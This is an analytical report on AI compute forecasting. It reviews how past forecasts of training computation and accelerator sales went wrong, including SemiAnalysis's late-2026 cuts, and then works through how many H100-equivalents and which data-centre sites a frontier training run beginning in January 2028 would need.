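The match for 2025 is partly luck, because Dean's starting stock was too high and his growth rate too low, and the two errors cancelled out after one year. If sales continue at their recent pace, the low growth rate will outweigh the high starting stock, and his forecast for 2027 will be about a quarter too low. But Epoch AI's sales estimates are still too uncertain to rule out his figures.

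Dean's forecast for Nvidia's Rubin chip shows how much a count in H100-equivalents depends on the number format. He expected Rubin to reach 6,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, six times the H100's speed. Nvidia specifies 4,000 TFLOP/s, a third less. But Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s by Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, almost 50% more than the six Dean expected.

Dean's forecasts for companies were also close to later estimates after the first year. He estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected the leading company's capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which implies 1.56 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.74 million, with an interval that includes Dean's figure. He estimated Google and Meta's share of the world's chips at 34% at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI puts it at roughly one third a year later.

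In 2025, hardware arrived roughly on the schedule forecast in the AI 2027 scenario, but AI progress was slower than forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with particularly slow gains on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. The shortfall must therefore have come from what developers managed to do with the hardware. The group also expects growth in training computation to slow down.

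### SemiAnalysis cuts its forecast twice

SemiAnalysis forecasts accelerator sales in much more detail. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model* covers 22 vendors, more than 85 products and over 60 buyers. Analysts use orders for silicon wafers, packaging and HBM to estimate how many chips suppliers could make, then reconcile that estimate with separately tracked shipments.

On 13 November 2026, eleven days after its previous release, SemiAnalysis sharply lowered its forecast of AI accelerator spending. Only paying subscribers receive the notes explaining each release, so the public figures come from summaries. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) gives most of them, and *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the rest. The previous forecast's amounts for 2027 to 2029 can be calculated from the percentage changes.

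| Year | Spending forecast on 2 November | On 13 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About $392 billion | $392 billion | About 0 |
| 2027 | $770 billion | $627 billion | −19% |
| 2028 | $1,050 billion | $758 billion | −28% |
| 2029 | $1,350 billion | $796 billion | −41% |
| 2030 | $1,531 billion | $923 billion | −40% |

The number of chips matters more to a hardware forecaster than what buyers pay for them, and the forecast for it changed less. Forecast spending for 2030 is 40% lower, but the forecast area of silicon in the chips is only 15% lower and the amount of HBM 12% lower. Forecast spending per unit of silicon therefore fell by about 29%, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the cut in spending. For 2028, the forecast for HBM fell by 30% and the forecast for spending by 28%, so lower prices cannot be the main explanation.

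Even in the revised model, silicon area grows 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, while spending grows only 21% and 5%. For both to hold, the price per unit of silicon area would have to fall by about a third each year. An analyst who converted the spending forecast into chips at today's prices would conclude that growth had nearly stopped by 2029.

SemiAnalysis said it made the revision mainly because AI companies were adding new yearly revenue more slowly and because lenders and investors had become more cautious, especially about data centres without a large cloud company behind them. The American midterm elections mattered less, although their outcome delayed 5.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Most of the cuts were to forecasts for Nvidia, which sells more to small cloud companies. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of Nvidia's computing revenue in 2030 by 66%. It left its forecast of Broadcom's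 shipments unchanged and lowered only the prices, because cheaper HBM makes the chips cheaper.

金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026) reports that by 9 December SemiAnalysis had again cut its forecast for 2028 spending, to $590 billion, 44% below its 2 November figure. It had raised its 2027 forecast to $726 billion, so it now expected spending to fall in 2028. SemiAnalysis also expected the AI companies' new yearly revenue to drop from $33 billion in the third quarter to between $20 billion and $25 billion in the fourth. Token use was still rising, but falling prices were offsetting the gain.

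SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres site by site, and its forecast for the end of 2026, the nearest year, changed little over six months. It changed by about 1% for data centres that large North American cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for rented space. For a year that close, the buildings are already under construction and the chips are on order, but most customers have yet to decide what to buy for 2029, and some have yet to find the money.

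### What the errors have in common

| Forecast | Method | Error | Step responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Compute (2018) | Trend in the largest training runs | 280 times too high by May 2020 | Assumed growth in spending |
| Hestness and colleagues (2019), text | Learning curves | Parameters 2 to 3 times too high | Architecture |
| Hestness and colleagues (2019), images | Learning curves | Missed the target with 29 times the data | No floor in the curve |
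| Thompson and colleagues (2020) | Error against computation in past papers | Over 300 times too high for object detection | Fitted exponent; fixed methods |
| CSET (2022) | Limits on cost, chips and engineering | Right about the trend; growth went on at 3.8-fold a year | How far spending could still rise |
| Dean (2025) | Growth in chip supply | Right for 2025, probably too low for 2027 | Growth rate |
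| SemiAnalysis (2 November 2026) | Orders and shipments | Cut by 28–41% for 2028 to 2030 | Prices and financing |

The largest errors came from estimates of how big a model or a budget would become, rather than from the formulas for FLOPs or chips applied afterward. Those estimates depended on decisions that people had not yet made. Each forecaster extended one trend and assumed that nobody would react to it. But developers stopped paying for eightfold yearly growth in costs, researchers responded to an expensive benchmark by finding cheaper methods or moving on to other tests, and investors held back money in response to slower revenue. Chip designers also react, as Nvidia did to the communication bottleneck that Pati and colleagues had projected.

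Earlier forecasts erred in both directions, so no single correction would fix them. Extrapolations from before 2021 mostly overestimated the computation that developers would use or need. Forecasts of chip sales made at the start of the boom were too low. Bajarin (2026), in *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, recalls a 2022 forecast that the whole semiconductor market would reach $1 trillion in 2030, a level it reached four years early. He attributes the biggest misses to the equipment around the accelerators, which had to scale up with them faster than analysts expected.

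A forecast can also reach a correct total through wrong steps. Dean got the number of chips for 2025 right from a wrong stock and a wrong growth rate. The 2019 paper got the size of language models nearly right, but for a design that developers were about to abandon. Someone who checked only those totals would have trusted Dean's wrong growth rate for 2027 and the paper's wrong memory traffic for transformers.

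## A worked forecast for a training run in 2028

The example is the largest training run that begins in January 2028. The author calculated all the results from the newest figures published as of early December 2026, or from assumptions where nobody has published any.

### How much computation

The forecast starts from the 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP that Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released that September. The growth trend is measured between release dates, so the forecast also needs a release date for the 2028 model. If the training run lasts 120 days, it will end around the beginning of May. Four more months for testing would put the release in September 2028, two years after Astra's.

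Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate is that frontier training computation grows fivefold a year. Two years of growth at that rate would multiply Astra's training computation by 25, to 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP.

Growth may be slower than this, because part of the past growth came from longer runs, and runs can't get much longer. Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and estimated that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth becomes 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6-fold. The supply of chips suggests a similar rate. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A developer with a constant share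 of that total and runs of constant length could not increase its training compute any faster. Threefold annual growth gives 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The record has lately grown only 1.7-fold a year.

An H100 running at 35% of its 16-bit peak of 990 TFLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 120 days. The 35% is an assumption, in line with estimates for GPT-4. Dividing the computation by that output gives the number of chips:

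| Growth per year | Growth over two years | Training computation | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 25× | 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP | 6.5 million |
| 3-fold | 9× | 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.4 million |
| 1.7-fold | 2.9× | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 760,000 |

A forecaster who started from Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025) and counted only to January 2028 would get 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP at fivefold annual growth and 7.8 × 10^27 at threefold, or about 8 million and 2 million H100s. These are close to the figures in the table, but only because two mistakes offset each other. Starting from Grok 4 makes the forecast too high because the record has since fallen behind the trend, while counting only to January makes it too low because it ignores the months between the start of a run and the release.

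### Checking the formula against GPT-6 Astra

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that Astra trained on more than 100,000 units of Grace Blackwell hardware. The article calls these units server racks, which can't be right, because that many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, or 18 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "more than 100,000 GPUs".

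At 2,500 TFLOP/s each and 35% utilisation, 100,000 such GPUs take 124 days to perform 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the assumed 120 days. This match is weaker support than it seems, because the estimate for Astra may already rest on the same GPU count. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI estimates undisclosed computation partly from the hardware a developer used.

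PC Gamer also reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for later models. If they were all of the same type, a 120-day run on them would use 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP. By September 2027, threefold growth would take the record to 2.8 × 10^27 and fivefold growth to 4.7 × 10^27, so the plan fits either rate.

### Finding room for the chips

According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 27 November 2026, Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana has no working chips yet and should have 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028 and 5.2 million a year later. The earlier projection of 3.7 million by January 2028 is out of date.

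Two other sites could have more than 2 million in time for a January start. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* projects 2.25 million in the last quarter of 2027 for a campus in Iowa that Meta may use. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1.5 million now, and its computing hardware can draw 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects 1,531 megawatts by 2027, which would be enough for about 2.4 million if the chips were equally efficient. Some larger sites come slightly too late. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 4.5 million in the second quarter of 2028, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects 4.2 million at a site in Shackelford County, Texas, in the last quarter of that year. A developer could still start on fewer chips and add more during the run, which Epoch AI considers possible with some engineering effort.

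So the run at threefold growth would fill the largest single site, and the run at fivefold growth would need nearly three of them. This makes fivefold growth less likely but doesn't rule it out. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Continuing that trend from 1.5 million H100-equivalents would give 6 million by January 2028, far more than the construction plans would provide. But Astra's 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to only about 250,000 H100s, and a developer with all of Colossus 2 to itself could use six times that amount today.

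The site figures are uncertain. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. According to its *AI data centers*, its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026, so the database may be missing a larger site. Projections also change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 2 December the projection for Google's own campus in Cedar Rapids rose from 670,000 to 2.48 million H100-equivalents.

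### Precision, a longer run and several sites

Comparing these chip counts with site capacities can mislead, because Epoch AI rates chips by 8-bit speed and the formula above uses 16-bit speed. This makes no difference for the H100 and the GB200, but a Rubin chip counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents and does the 16-bit work of only four H100s.

The projection for Hyperion comes to about 2,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, twice the figure for GB200 systems, which suggests chips of the Rubin generation or later. A developer training in 16 bits at such a site would need 2.2 times the rated capacity the formula gives.

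| Change to the run | Capacity needed at 5-fold growth | Capacity needed at 3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit, H100 or GB200, 120 days, 35%) | 6.5 million | 2.4 million |
| 16-bit training on Rubin | 14.3 million | 5.2 million |
| Utilisation of 21%, as in the training of Beam | 10.9 million | 3.9 million |
| 8-bit training, 50% faster in practice | 4.4 million | 1.6 million |
| 260 days instead of 120 | 3.0 million | 1.1 million |
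| 8-bit training and 260 days | 2.0 million | 730,000 |

The run at fivefold growth fits on one site only if the developer trains at 8-bit precision and for more than eight months. A run that long also delays the release by almost five months, during which a competitor with more chips could get ahead.

Using several sites avoids that delay. Google is probably in the best position to do it. The 17 Google sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 projections total about 5.3 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. This is still less than the 6.5 million that fivefold growth requires, and Google would have to stop serving its users from all 17 sites. Microsoft is also connecting its AI data centres to one another, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure*. OpenAI used its Stargate data centre in Texas for Astra, according to 吕 (2026), *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*.

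A company's total fleet is less of an obstacle. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If its fleet grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, it will have 19 million by the end of 2027. The run at fivefold growth would use a third of that fleet, and the run at threefold growth would use an eighth. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in an interview that it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up around half of its GPUs for three months, because it also needs them for serving and experiments. Using a third would stay below that level but would still be a much larger commitment than Astra was.

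### The model and its memory

At 20 tokens per parameter, 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP is enough to train a dense model of 14 trillion parameters on 280 trillion tokens. Nobody is likely to build this model, because it would be very expensive to serve, some of the computation will go into reinforcement learning, and the leading developers mostly build sparse models. If half the computation went into post-training, the same rule would give 9.9 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens.

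Suppose a sparse model has one parameter in thirty active and the developer trains it on 120 tokens per active parameter. The training state (parameters, gradients and optimiser state) takes 12 bytes per parameter with Adam and no 32-bit copy of the parameters.

| | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 14 trillion | 5.7 trillion |
| Total parameters | 14 trillion | 170 trillion |
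| Training tokens | 280 trillion | 690 trillion |
| Training state | 170 TB | 2,060 TB |
| H100s needed to hold it (80 GB each) | 2,100 | 26,000 |
| Rubin chips needed to hold it (288 GB each) | 580 | 7,100 |

Even the sparse model's training state fits in the memory of 0.4% of the 6.5 million H100s, or 0.6% at 18 bytes per parameter. For a dense model of this size with 120 layers and a batch of 34 million tokens, activations would need about 700 TB of the chips' more than 500,000 TB, if the software kept one array per layer. Memory capacity therefore has almost no influence on the total number of chips, but it determines how many must share one copy of the model.

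Memory bandwidth is closer to being a bottleneck for the sparse model. If each copy of the model takes up 26,000 H100s, the cluster holds about 250 copies, and a batch of 34 million tokens gives each copy 134,000. Each expert receives one token in thirty, so if the developer splits the batch into 16 microbatches, an expert gets about 280 tokens at a time, slightly fewer than the roughly 296 an H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. With a batch of 4 million tokens, each expert would get only 33 at a time, and the chips would spend most of their time waiting for parameters to load from memory.

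The network between chips limits the dense model in a similar way. With copies of 2,100 H100s, the same batch of 34 million tokens gives each copy about 11,000, but on an ordinary network a copy needs about 20,000 for its computation to last as long as the exchange of gradients. To reach that number, the developer would have to spread each copy over about 3,900 chips, which adds traffic inside the copy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected utilisation on such networks to start falling at about 10^28 FLOP, which lies between the two growth cases.

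At threefold growth, arithmetic therefore sets the chip count. At fivefold growth, arithmetic still sets the minimum, but limited bandwidth probably lowers utilisation and so raises the number of chips needed, as the row for 21% utilisation shows.

### The range

To calculate the range, each input is given a 90% interval that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The answer is in H100-equivalents, based on the 8-bit rating, so readers can compare it directly with a site's capacity.

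| Input | Median | 90% range | Factor either way | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computation, for two years | 3-fold | 1.5- to 6-fold | 4.0 | 58% |
| Peak speed per H100-equivalent, TFLOP/s | 945 | 450–1,980 | 2.1 | 17% |
| Length of the run, days | 140 | 70–280 | 2.0 | 14% |
| Utilisation | 32% | 20–50% | 1.6 | 6% |
| Computation of GPT-6 Astra, FLOP | 9.4 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 | 1.5 | 5% |
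| **H100-equivalents needed** | **2.3 million** | **380,000 to 14.5 million** | **6.2** | **100%** |

The ranges are judgements. The growth range starts a little below the record's recent pace and ends at sixfold, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for its trend, which starts at fourfold. The chance of growth above fivefold is only 11%, and anyone with more faith in the long trend would raise it. The slowest speed is for 16-bit training on Rubin, and the fastest is for 8-bit training at full speed. The longest run is just over the nine-month economic limit.

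The median is close to the capacity of the largest single site, so there is roughly an even chance that the run will need more than one site. The median is also close to the projection in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in late 2025, that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

Knowing the growth rate exactly would narrow the range to 720,000 to 7.7 million, while knowing the peak speed exactly would leave it at 440,000 to 12.4 million. A better estimate of growth would therefore reduce the uncertainty far more than better information about chips.

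The top of the range is probably too high because the calculation treats the inputs as independent. A developer planning a very large run has more reason to train for longer and in 8 bits, because otherwise it could not find enough chips. If growth had a correlation of 0.5 with both run length and speed, the range would shrink to between 740,000 and 7.4 million chips. The low end of this narrower range is harder to believe, because a developer with a modest run has no particular reason to hurry it or to avoid 8-bit training.

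### What to watch in 2027

An early test of the forecast comes on 1 June 2027. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question about whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before that date. Astra is only 6% short of that threshold, and even 1.5-fold yearly growth would bring the record to 1.3 × 10^27 by then, so a "yes" would provide little evidence about the growth rate. If the answer were "no", that would be surprising, and it would be reasonable to lower the median growth rate from threefold to twofold, unless developers had stopped disclosing enough for anyone to tell whether the threshold had been reached. Lowering the rate would cut the forecast by more than half, to about 1 million H100-equivalents.

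Each of the other observations changes one input. The record in September 2027 becomes the new starting point, and the calculation keeps threefold growth for the remaining year.

| Observation during 2027 | Multiply the forecast by | New median |
|---|---|---|
| The record reaches 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP by September | 1.7 | 3.9 million |
| The record is still 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in September | 0.33 | 780,000 |
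| Leading developers train in 16 bits on Rubin | 2.1 | 4.9 million |
| They train in 8 bits at nearly full speed | 0.48 | 1.1 million |
| The largest runs take nine months | 0.52 | 1.2 million |
| Large runs report 20% utilisation | 1.6 | 3.7 million |
| Large runs report 50% utilisation | 0.63 | 1.5 million |

Construction delays limit how much compute a developer can use, even if it wants more. If neither QTS Cedar Rapids nor the expansion of Colossus 2 is ready by January 2028, the largest site might still have 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Training there for 120 days in 16-bit precision on GB200s at 35% utilisation would use 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, 36% less than threefold growth implies. Satellite images would show such a delay months ahead.

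One announcement can include several of these observations. Suppose that in September 2027 a developer releases a model trained with 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP and says that the run took nine months. The record would be on the fivefold trend, which would multiply the forecast for 2028 by 1.7, but the length of the run would multiply it by 0.52. Together they would lower the forecast slightly, to 2 million H100-equivalents, although journalists would probably treat the record as a sign that demand for chips is accelerating.
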